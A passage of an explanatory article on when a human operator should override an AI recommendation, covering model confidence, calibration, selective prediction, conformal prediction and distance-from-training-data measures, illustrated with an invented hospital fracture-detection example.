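# Using Model Confidence and Distance from Training Data to Decide When a Human Should Override an AI Recommendation

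## What choice does the operator face, and what do the two signals say about it?

An AI decision-support system recommends an answer or an action, and a person, the operator, decides whether to follow it. The operator overrides a recommendation by replacing it with another decision, whether their own, a colleague's or a second model's. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, and armed forces increasingly use them for targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that the US military's Maven Smart System had 20,000 active users by 2025 and that every American combatant command held licences for it by early 2026.

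An operator gains little from an AI system by rechecking every recommendation from scratch, but passes on all its mistakes by never rechecking. Engineers therefore look for signals that help identify which recommendations to recheck. Two such signals are the model's confidence in its answer and the distance between the current case and the model's training examples.

A hypothetical example shows how the two signals work. A hospital trains a model on X-rays of adult limbs, all taken on the same machine. For each new image, the model recommends "fracture" or "no fracture", and an emergency department doctor accepts or overrides the recommendation. Later, without retraining the model, the hospital starts using it on children's X-rays and buys a second machine whose images have a different contrast.

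Children's X-rays are difficult for a model trained on adults. Growing bones have growth plates, strips of cartilage that show up on an X-ray as dark lines. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* describes how these mimic fracture lines. Some fractures also occur only in childhood, so the model has no examples of them.

Much of the official interest in models that signal their own uncertainty comes from the worry that the doctor may not notice that the model has got worse. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describe the aim as building systems that "know what they don't know", so that they are useful where they perform well and do no harm elsewhere. One of their examples resembles the invented hospital. Developers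 can train a medical classifier to give uncertain answers on blurred or corrupted images, but it may still fail when it moves to a hospital with different equipment, because they did not train it for that change.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, caution military commanders that a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work on images of Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different, and that operators cannot always see the drop in performance. In a later brief on the same subject, CSET advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use such a system, and to train operators in its limits. Safety engineers also want the system itself to warn of unfamiliar conditions. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance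 of AI and Autonomous Systems*, treat the detection of unfamiliar inputs as something that can trigger human intervention or a safe fallback. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), meaningful safety metrics for a model are nearly impossible to develop if the system cannot recognise when it has left the conditions its designers planned for.

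### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The training distribution is the population of cases from which the training examples came. For the invented hospital, that means images of adult limbs taken on one machine, with each kind of fracture as common as it is among that hospital's patients. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same population and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source or population.

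The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can be unclear. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. The network was right on 93.7% of the original photographs, then on 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they were brightened in three steps. At the first step the images have plainly changed, but the network still classifies four in five correctly, so whether to call them OOD is a matter of choice.

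Researchers distinguish two main ways in which new inputs can differ from the training distribution. In the first, covariate shift, familiar classes look different. For example, a broken wrist imaged on the second X-ray machine appears at a different contrast but is still a broken wrist. The probability of meeting an input x, p(x), changes, while the probability that the label y is correct for that input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues list causes familiar to hospitals, including faulty sensors, gaps in the training sample and use in a setting the designers did not plan for.

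Semantic shift introduces a class that was absent from the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts a vision system having to flag a bicycle as an unknown concept (semantic shift) with one having to work at night among familiar objects (covariate shift). A model with labels only for cats and dogs cannot correctly label an aeroplane, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. This is why much of the detection literature concentrates on new classes. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the model should make no prediction in such cases. In the hospital, a patient with a dislocated elbow and no break is a difficult case, because "no fracture" would be true but could send an injured person home.

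Children's X-rays have features of both covariate and semantic shift. The labels are unchanged but the bones look different, which suggests covariate shift. But a dark line near the end of a bone may mean a fracture in an adult and a healthy growth plate in a child, so the link between appearance and label has also changed. Hodge and colleagues call this concept shift and count it as a form of semantic shift. Real population changes often mix the types. The distinction still matters to the operator, because the model may well remain correct under covariate shift but cannot correctly label a case from a new class.

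### Confidence and distance

A classifier gives each possible answer a score, and the scores add up to one. The simplest measure of confidence is the highest score. If "fracture" gets 0.93 and "no fracture" 0.07, the model recommends "fracture" with 93% confidence. If the model is well calibrated, answers given with 93% confidence are right 93% of the time. Rudner and Toner warn against taking calibration for granted, since training aims at accurate answers rather than accurate percentages. The classifier also can't answer "none of the above". Rudner and Toner imagine a model that reads handwritten zip codes and must still divide its scores among the ten digits when a bug is splattered across the page.

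A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, on the way to its answer. Images that share features the network has learned to detect tend to have similar embeddings. To measure how far a new image is from the training data, the hospital can store the embeddings of all its training images, compute the new image's embedding, and find the distance to the closest stored one, called the nearest-neighbour distance. Many versions use the distance to the k-th closest embedding instead, such as the tenth, so that one stray training image does not make an unusual case look familiar.

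Before the hospital can act on either number, someone has to pick a threshold, the value at which the hospital treats a case differently. The hospital might send an image to a radiologist whenever confidence falls below 90%, or whenever the distance exceeds a value that 95% of ordinary adult images fall below. A distance of 14.2 is only meaningful when compared with the distances of images the hospital already knows about.

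### Unusual, unsure or wrong

People tend to confuse three questions: whether the input is unusual, whether the model is unsure, and whether its answer is wrong. Only the third matters to the patient, and neither signal measures it directly.

Li and colleagues argue that the signals do not even settle whether an input is out of distribution. Distance measures how far an image's embedding lies from the training embeddings, but an image from a quite different population can land close by if the network never learned the features that distinguish it. Low confidence means that no known label scores clearly above the others, which also happens with ordinary images that are hard to read. Conversely, their cat-and-dog classifier may label an aeroplane with high confidence.

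The invented hospital will see every combination of the two signals with right and wrong recommendations. For example, an adult imaged on the old machine has a hairline crack, but the model recommends "no fracture" at 97% confidence, even though the image is similar to those it was trained on. An image of a seven-year-old's forearm is far from all the training images, yet the model's recommendation is correct.

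The second case is common in practice. The review *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* reports a test of one product on 2,634 X-rays of children at a French centre. The makers intended the product for adults, but it still correctly judged whether there was a fracture 92.6% of the time. A rule that overrode it on every child would have discarded many correct readings. "Child" is also too broad a category, since accuracy in the same review fell to 83.0% for children with a limb in a cast. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* tested three tools on 3,414 X-rays of children and found that they caught 88.4% to 94.7% of the injuries in forearms and lower legs, but 72.8% to 91.6% of those in elbows.

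Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every in-distribution one, and counted how many of a network's errors it would catch across 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. When the OOD images belonged to new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the experiments, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. When the OOD images were merely altered, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. One of the networks even misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on.

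*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that the stated purpose of most work on out-of-distribution detection is to catch wrong answers, but that the work instead tests whether a method can tell one dataset from another. A good result on that test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the method would help a doctor catch the AI's mistakes.

### Scoring a signal

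The usual score for a signal is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases that the signal flags against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

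In an example with five X-rays, the model is wrong on two, at distances 9 and 4 from the training data, and right on three, at distances 2, 3 and 6. Pairing each wrong case with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong case has the larger distance in every pair except 4 and 6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Here "positive" meant "wrong answer", but in most OOD papers it means "from another dataset". The same signal can score very differently under the two definitions, so the first thing to check about any AUROC is what counted as positive. Li and colleagues give an example of a signal that fails by the OOD standard. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a distance in embedding space to tell dogs from the familiar classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn the features that separate a dog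 from a cat.

AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare the positive cases are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends a second measure for when they are rare, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged cases are truly positive. Suppose the hospital's model is wrong on 1% of 10,000 images, and a distance threshold performs very well, flagging 90% of the wrong recommendations and only 10% of the right ones. It flags 90 wrong recommendations and 990 right ones, so the model is still right on about 92% of the 1,080 flagged images.

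### Two ways to misjudge a recommendation

An operator can accept a wrong recommendation or reject a right one. Avoiding both is what researchers call appropriate reliance.

The first error has received more attention, partly because it has a well-known psychological cause. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and notes that people may favour the system's output even when other information contradicts it. Warning signals are supposed to counter this. But a stricter threshold flags more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones, so if the operator overrides every flagged recommendation, the second error becomes more common as the first becomes rarer.

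The way errors are counted also matters. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold for each signal and accepts an answer only if the input looks in-distribution and the confidence is high enough. Its scoring counts any OOD input that gets through as a false accept, even if the model answered correctly. That suits the dislocated elbow but not the seven-year-old's forearm, which the model read correctly. A hospital that tuned its thresholds to this score would be penalised for accepting good readings like that one.

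A doctor who reversed the model's recommendation on all 1,080 flagged X-rays would correct 90 mistakes and make 990 new ones. A doctor who read the images afresh might do better or worse than the model, and the signal doesn't indicate which. A warning signal supports an override only if whoever takes over is more likely to be right than the model. For the flagged images, that means being right more than 92% of the time, and the first person to read an X-ray in an emergency department is often not a radiologist.

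## How is a model's confidence computed, and when can it be believed?

A neural network calculates the confidence shown beside a recommendation, such as "93%", in two steps. It first gives each possible answer a raw score, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and dividing each value by the total, so that they add up to one. Neither step measures how often the model is right.

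Suppose the invented hospital's network gives "fracture" a score of 3 and "no fracture" a score of 1. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ about 2.7, the confidence in "fracture" is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. Scores of −3 and −5 would give the same confidence, because only the difference between the scores matters. An image that matches neither answer well can therefore get the same confidence as one that matches "fracture" closely.

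Other models compute confidence by counting votes. A random forest, a common choice for tables of data such as blood results, consists of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the cases. If 410 of 500 trees vote for a diagnosis, the forest's confidence in it is 0.82. This number measures how much the trees agree, and trees trained on overlapping data can agree on a mistake. Engineers can also build an ensemble of neural networks, typically by training about five from different random starting points and averaging their softmax probabilities.

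### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, the hospital needs X-rays with known answers that it did not use for training. It sorts them into bins by the model's confidence, then compares the mean confidence in each bin with the share of recommendations that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

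In an invented example, a model classifies 100 X-rays, which are grouped into two bins by confidence. In the first bin, its mean confidence is 0.95 and it gets 51 of 60 right, an accuracy of 0.85. In the second, its mean confidence is 0.65 and it gets 24 of 40 right, an accuracy of 0.60. The model is overconfident by 0.10 in the first bin and 0.05 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

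The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the model had got 32 of the 40 right instead of 24, it would have been overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, with an ECE of 0.12. But putting the same 100 cases in a single bin would give an ECE of zero, because the mean confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.83.

A model can also have a perfect ECE even though its confidence scores are of no use to the operator. If it is right on 75% of cases and gives every case 75% confidence, its ECE is zero. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore uses ECE only as a secondary check and relies mainly on measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. A constant prediction doesn't get a good Brier score just by matching the average.

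### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made the overconfidence of neural networks widely known in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Their 110-layer network, which sorted small photographs into 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much smaller, older design. They suggested that this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident.

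Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 1, scores of 3 and 1 give a confidence of 0.88, as before. At a temperature of 2, the scores become 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence drops to 0.73. Engineers choose the temperature that makes the true answers most probable on a set of held-out cases. The answer with the highest score stays the same, so the model's recommendations don't change. In the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

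Models are no longer always overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several newer image networks were underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of test photographs correctly but had an ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling, which can raise confidence by using a temperature below 1, reduced the ECE to 0.016. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) report that boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, also tend to be underconfident. Someone therefore has to measure whether a given model is overconfident or underconfident, because an operator can't assume either.

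### Calibrated scores can rank cases badly

An operator who uses confidence to pick out doubtful recommendations needs wrong answers to get lower confidence than right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this ranking. A model that is right on 75% of cases and gives every answer 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the operator find the mistakes. Another model with the same accuracy might give 99% to every right answer and 97% to every wrong one. Its calibration is terrible, yet a threshold of 98% catches every mistake.

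A hospital that chooses its confidence threshold by testing cut-offs on past cases with known answers only needs scores that rank cases well. If it instead calculates from costs that it should recheck anything with less than a 95% chance of being right, it also needs calibrated scores, so that recommendations with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that a hospital with miscalibrated scores can either recalibrate them or move the threshold to compensate, provided that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Both lead to the same decisions, and both require the hospital to measure how accuracy varies with confidence.

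Neither repair helps if cases with the same confidence have very different chances of being right. Suppose the model reads 100 wrists and 100 elbows, all with 80% confidence, and gets 95 of the wrists and 65 of the elbows right. It is right on 160 of the 200, so the 80% is well calibrated. But any confidence threshold that sends the elbows to a radiologist also sends the wrists. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this hidden variation the grouping loss.

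Recalibration does little to improve the ranking of cases by confidence. With two possible answers, temperature scaling can't change the order of the cases, since a larger gap between the scores always gives a higher confidence. With more answers, it can reorder them slightly. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested three networks on photographs in 100 classes and found that temperature scaling improved the ECE but hardly improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Ensembles of five networks improved the separation most, because averaging can change the order. Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning assigns the same confidence to every case in a bin, so a threshold can't separate those cases.

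### Choosing which cases to hand over

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. In the invented hospital, abstaining means that a radiologist reads the image. C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in 1957, in research on character recognition. As *Odds Law* (2026) writes the rule, the system should accept the model's answer if its chance of being right exceeds

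1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of an error).

The rule follows from comparing average losses. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average loss from accepting it is (1 − p) times the loss from an error, while the loss from abstaining is fixed. If the loss from a wrong reading is 20 times the loss from using a radiologist's time, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 95%.

The fixed cost of abstaining has to include the mistakes of whoever takes over, so the same model needs a different threshold depending on who that is. If the radiologist is wrong on 3% of the images, each handover costs 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.6 units, and the threshold falls to 92%. If an exhausted junior doctor takes over instead and is wrong on 15% of them, each handover costs 4 units, and the hospital should accept the model's answer at any confidence above 80%.

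Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate, but leaves fewer of them. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off. Coverage is the share of cases the model still answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases. For the 100 invented X-rays, risk is 25% at full coverage. A threshold that separates the two bins keeps 60 cases with 9 errors, so coverage is 60% and risk is 15%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts an early demonstration with deep networks, in which Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced an image classifier's error to 2% at 60% coverage. They counted an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

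Rabanser and Papernot compare a model's actual curve with the one it would have if it ranked every right answer above every wrong one. The invented model has 75 right answers, so with perfect ranking it could answer 60 cases without error. Its actual accuracy at that coverage is 85%, which leaves a gap of 15 percentage points that better ranking might close. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, because certain X-rays are ambiguous to anyone.

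### When does abstaining raise accuracy?

Dropping the least confident cases doesn't always raise accuracy. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition. Raising the threshold from a to b removes the cases with confidence between a and b, which raises accuracy only if the model was less accurate on those cases than on the ones that remain. This is because the accuracy before the change was an average of the accuracies on the two groups, weighted by their sizes. For the invented X-rays, 0.75 = 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.85, so removing the 40% of cases with 60% accuracy raises accuracy from 75% to 85%.

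So accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, no band of confidence is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. Doku calls a band that breaks this rule an inversion zone. A simpler condition, rank alignment, rules out inversion zones by requiring that a case with higher confidence is never less likely to be right than one with lower confidence. Accuracy can rise steadily even without it. For example, if a model is right on 50%, 45% and 99% of the cases in three equally large bands, from low confidence to high, the middle band is out of order, but accuracy still rises each time the threshold moves up a band.

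Doku tested the condition on 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of American patient records. A model had to assign each stay to one of 12 care pathways, and its accuracy rose at every threshold:

| Confidence threshold | Cases the model answers | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

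Abstaining worked as it should here, but the model still wasn't much use, because it had to leave 92% of the cases to people to reach 86% accuracy.

The condition failed when Doku trained a model on people's earlier film ratings and tested it on later ones. The confidence signal was the number of ratings the model had seen for the person and for the film. Dropping the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 points on a five-point scale, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035. Doku attributes this to the signal measuring how much data the model has, when many of the errors came from changes in taste, which can also affect people with many past ratings.

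Setting new thresholds from recent ratings did not help, because the cases were ranked in the wrong order. Doku got better results by training five models and treating disagreement among them as low confidence. The error fell from 1.024 when the system kept every prediction to 1.001 when it dropped a quarter of them. Inversion zones can also come from a badly designed score. On advertising data, a hand-made score put more successful cases in the low-confidence band than in the middle one, and a score learned from the same information removed the problem.

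Doku's evidence that changing conditions do damage comes mainly from the film ratings, and a count of ratings is a cruder signal than a softmax probability. The theorem is arithmetic, so it applies to any signal with a threshold, including distance from the training data. But it covers only the cases the model keeps, not how well the radiologist reads the others.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the operator a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

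1. The hospital sets aside some X-rays with known answers that it did not use for training, say 99 of them.
2. It gives each X-ray a score for how badly the model did, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer.
3. It decides how often the sets should contain the right answer, say 90% of the time, and sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest. It takes the 90th score, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Suppose that score is 0.70.
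4. For each new X-ray, it puts into the set every answer that would score 0.70 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model gives "fracture" 0.88 and "no fracture" 0.12, the set contains only "fracture". At 0.60 and 0.40, it contains both answers, and the hospital can ask a radiologist to decide. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the general rule, in which the system hands over any case whose set is larger than a chosen limit.

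The guarantee holds because, if the new X-ray comes from the same population as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the right answer "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of a selective classifier.

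The 90% is an average over all cases. The sets could contain the right answer for 95% of 900 adults and only 45% of 100 children and still reach 90% overall. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns against treating the overall figure as a guarantee for any subgroup. The figure can also differ between diagnoses, so a change in how common each diagnosis is can break the guarantee even if the images look the same, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows. For minority groups, *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) recommends calibrating each group separately. The invented hospital could do this for children once it had enough of their X-rays with known answers.

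The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases could swap places without changing the statistics. Real data often break this assumption, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease. Coverage, which had a target of 0.90, fell from 0.97 on familiar data to 0.22 on patients from another population. Two of the models gave nearly every new patient a set with just one answer, which looked decisive, but the sets were wrong for about three patients in four.

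It is hard to predict how much a shift in the data will affect coverage. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of prediction tasks disrupted by COVID-19, coverage stayed near the 90% target on familiar data but ranged from 12% to 100% on later data. Statistical tests detected a shift in every task, so they couldn't distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones. A method that keeps adjusting the prediction sets as results come in restored average coverage, but made the sets much less informative.

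### What happens to calibration when the data change?

Temperature scaling has a similar weakness, because the temperature is fitted to past cases. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate under distribution shift. Measurements on newer networks show the same problem, with some exceptions.

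In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained networks, on satellite images to which they added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04. At the third level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%, and the networks pretrained on satellite images had an average ECE of 0.400. After temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images, their average ECE was 0.403.

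Nearly all the networks became overconfident, so abstaining became less effective. On clean images, dropping the least confident 10% of answers made the rest more accurate, but this benefit shrank to nothing as the images got worse. Ensembles helped only partly. The Gaussian process, a different type of classifier, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud, but on clean images its error was three times that of the ordinary classifier.

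Simulated clouds are a poor substitute for the changes a model meets in a new hospital. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models and tested them on real changes, including new mammography scanners and different stains on tissue slides. The most effective fix for a single model was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for recalibration, at a ratio of about one to ten. This made confidence more reliable on the changed data but often less reliable on familiar data, so a hospital that still sees mostly familiar kinds of patients might not want to use it. Ensembles were better calibrated than single models, but adding the texture photographs often made their calibration worse. Recalibrating each network before averaging worked better.

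Hekler and colleagues found an exception among the newer, underconfident networks, whose calibration error fell as the image quality of photographs of everyday objects declined. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which here offset some of the initial underconfidence. Recalibrating on clean images beforehand removed this benefit. At the most severe level of damage, one network's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without any correction.

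The exception did not hold for medical images. After Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on images of skin lesions, calibration error rose along with the error rate as the images deteriorated. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on very large numbers of similar images. The satellite results do not fit this explanation well, because networks pretrained on satellite images became more overconfident than those pretrained on everyday photographs. But the two groups of networks also differed in size and design, so the cause remains unclear.

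A hospital can correct for some changes without new labels by giving more weight to the old calibration images that most resemble the new ones. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this works only if the link between image and answer stays the same and the old data include every kind of image the model now receives. A change in the mix of adult patients might satisfy both conditions, but children's X-rays, which show growth plates, satisfy neither. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* recommends collecting a new, representative calibration set in such cases. For the invented hospital, that means children's X-rays with answers that someone has confirmed.

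## How is distance from the training data measured?

Collecting X-rays with confirmed answers takes time. The hypothetical hospital can measure how far children's X-rays lie from its training images much sooner, because the calculation needs only the images. Researchers have proposed several methods, which differ mainly in whether they measure the distance to individual training images, the centre of a class, or the boundary between one answer and another.

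### The nearest-neighbour method

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, set out the most direct version. In the hospital it would work like this:

1. The hospital runs every training image through the network and stores its embedding, taken from the last layer before the answer scores.
2. It divides each embedding by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
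3. It does the same with the new X-ray and computes the straight-line distance from the new embedding to each stored one.
4. It sorts these distances from smallest to largest and takes the k-th.
5. It flags the X-ray if the k-th distance exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it computes the same distance for familiar images that it kept out of training, and picks the value that 95% of them fall below.

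Suppose k is 3 and the threshold is 0.35. An adult's wrist X-ray has its three nearest neighbours at 0.10, 0.14 and 0.22, so its distance is 0.22 and it passes. A child's wrist X-ray has its third-nearest neighbour at 0.60, so the hospital flags it. Because all the embeddings have length 1, the distance between any two depends only on the angle between them. A distance of 0.22 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees, 0.35 to about 20 and 0.60 to about 35.

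The method hardly works without dividing each embedding by its length. The standard score for a detector is its FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set to let through 95% of familiar ones. A lower score is better. Sun and colleagues found that normalising the embeddings in this way cut the FPR95 by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tended to have longer embeddings, and two long embeddings can lie far apart even when they point in nearly the same direction.

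The hospital can set the threshold without any unfamiliar images, which is useful because it can't know in advance what kinds will arrive. But the rule flags about 5% of familiar images by design. If the department X-rays 10,000 ordinary adults and 200 children, and the method flags every child's X-ray, about 500 of the 700 flagged X-rays will still be of ordinary adults.

SimAI, a platform from the engineering software company Ansys, uses a similar signal when it predicts the results of physical simulations for new shapes. Its help page, *Confidence Score*, describes a score based on the distance to the training examples and how much the outputs of nearby examples vary. The score is 1 at the 5th percentile of the training data's uncertainty and about 0.66 at the 95th, and scores below that count as "low". If the score depended only on distance, and the distances at those percentiles were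 0.05 and 0.35, a new case at a distance of 0.60 would score 0.39. This doesn't mean the prediction has a 39% chance of being right. Ansys tells users to check low-scoring predictions further rather than reject them automatically.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance compares the new case with each class as a whole. For an embedding z, the score is

d(z) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

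Here μ_c is the average embedding of class c. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the training embeddings spread around their class averages in each direction, and how deviations in different directions go together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, shrinks deviations in directions where training images vary a lot and magnifies the others. (Strictly, the formula gives the squared distance, but the ranking of cases is the same.)

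Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, which vary independently within each class with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1. An X-ray that differs from the class average by 0.3 in only the first number scores (0.3/0.3)² = 1, while one that differs by 0.3 in only the second scores (0.3/0.1)² = 9, although both are at a straight-line distance of 0.3 from the average.

The formula assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud, and that all the clouds have the same size, shape and orientation. The hospital's "fracture" class may not form a single cloud, because it covers wrists, ankles and hips. These may form separate clusters, with their average in the empty space between them. An image there would get a distance near zero even though no training image resembled it. The nearest-neighbour method doesn't make these assumptions, but it has to store individual embeddings instead of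 one average per class and one matrix.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested how much the assumptions matter. They compared two networks trained to sort ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images came from NINCO, a set of photographs checked to exclude anything belonging to those classes. The more accurate network (87.1%) had an FPR95 of 58.2%, compared with 31.3% for the other (84.5%). In the more accurate network, the lengths of the embeddings varied far more than they would in bell-shaped clouds. Images with long embeddings got large distances whether or not they were familiar, and unfamiliar images with short embeddings passed as familiar. Plain black or single-coloured images often have short embeddings, which helps explain why the method can miss inputs that look easy to catch.

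The remedy is again to divide each embedding by its length. This cut the more accurate network's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. The network had also failed 10 of 17 tests with artificial noise images, but it failed none after the change. Across 44 networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The nearest-neighbour method averaged 48.9%.

### The trust score

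Suppose the model recommends "no fracture" for an image whose closest neighbours are all broken wrists. Those neighbours are near, so neither of the distances above raises an alarm. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that uses the neighbours' labels:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

If the model recommends "fracture" for an X-ray, and the nearest "no fracture" image is 0.50 away and the nearest "fracture" image is 0.40 away, the trust score is 0.50/0.40 = 1.25. A score below 1 means that the X-ray is closer to another class than to the one the model chose. Before computing the score, Jiang and colleagues' method can drop a fraction of the images in each class, those in its sparsest regions, because they may be outliers.

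The trust score measures whether the neighbours' labels agree with the recommendation, whereas plain distance measures how unfamiliar the case is. Four invented X-rays, all with the recommendation "fracture", show how far the two can diverge:

| X-ray | Nearest "fracture" | Nearest "no fracture" | Distance to nearest image | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult wrist | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.25 |
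| Unusual adult wrist | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Adult wrist among healthy bones | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Child's wrist | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

The child's wrist is the farthest of the four from the training data, yet it has the highest trust score. The wrist among healthy bones is close to the training data, but the training images nearest to it don't match the recommendation. To catch both cases, a hospital would have to compute both the distance and the trust score.

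Jiang and colleagues prove that, given enough data and reasonably well-separated classes, a high trust score means that the model probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low one means that it probably disagrees. But even the best possible classifier makes mistakes when images are ambiguous. A hairline crack that looks exactly like healthy bone will have neighbours labelled "no fracture", so a wrong prediction of "no fracture" will get a high trust score.

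The researchers ranked test cases by trust score and by the model's confidence, then checked which ranking better separated right answers from wrong ones. On five standard datasets with fairly few variables, the trust score did better for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. Its advantage shrank as they trained a network on handwritten digits to higher accuracy. On larger image datasets it offered little or no improvement over confidence, and they describe the result for photographs in 100 classes as essentially negative. One possible reason is that a network's last layers already group images by the answer it will give, so an image's nearest neighbours usually have the same label as that answer.

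Suggested uses for the score include overriding the classifier when the score is low and sending the decision to a human operator. In experiments, low scores could identify cases where the model was more likely to be wrong. No people took part, so the experiments can't show whether a human operator would have decided those cases better.

### Distance from class centroids

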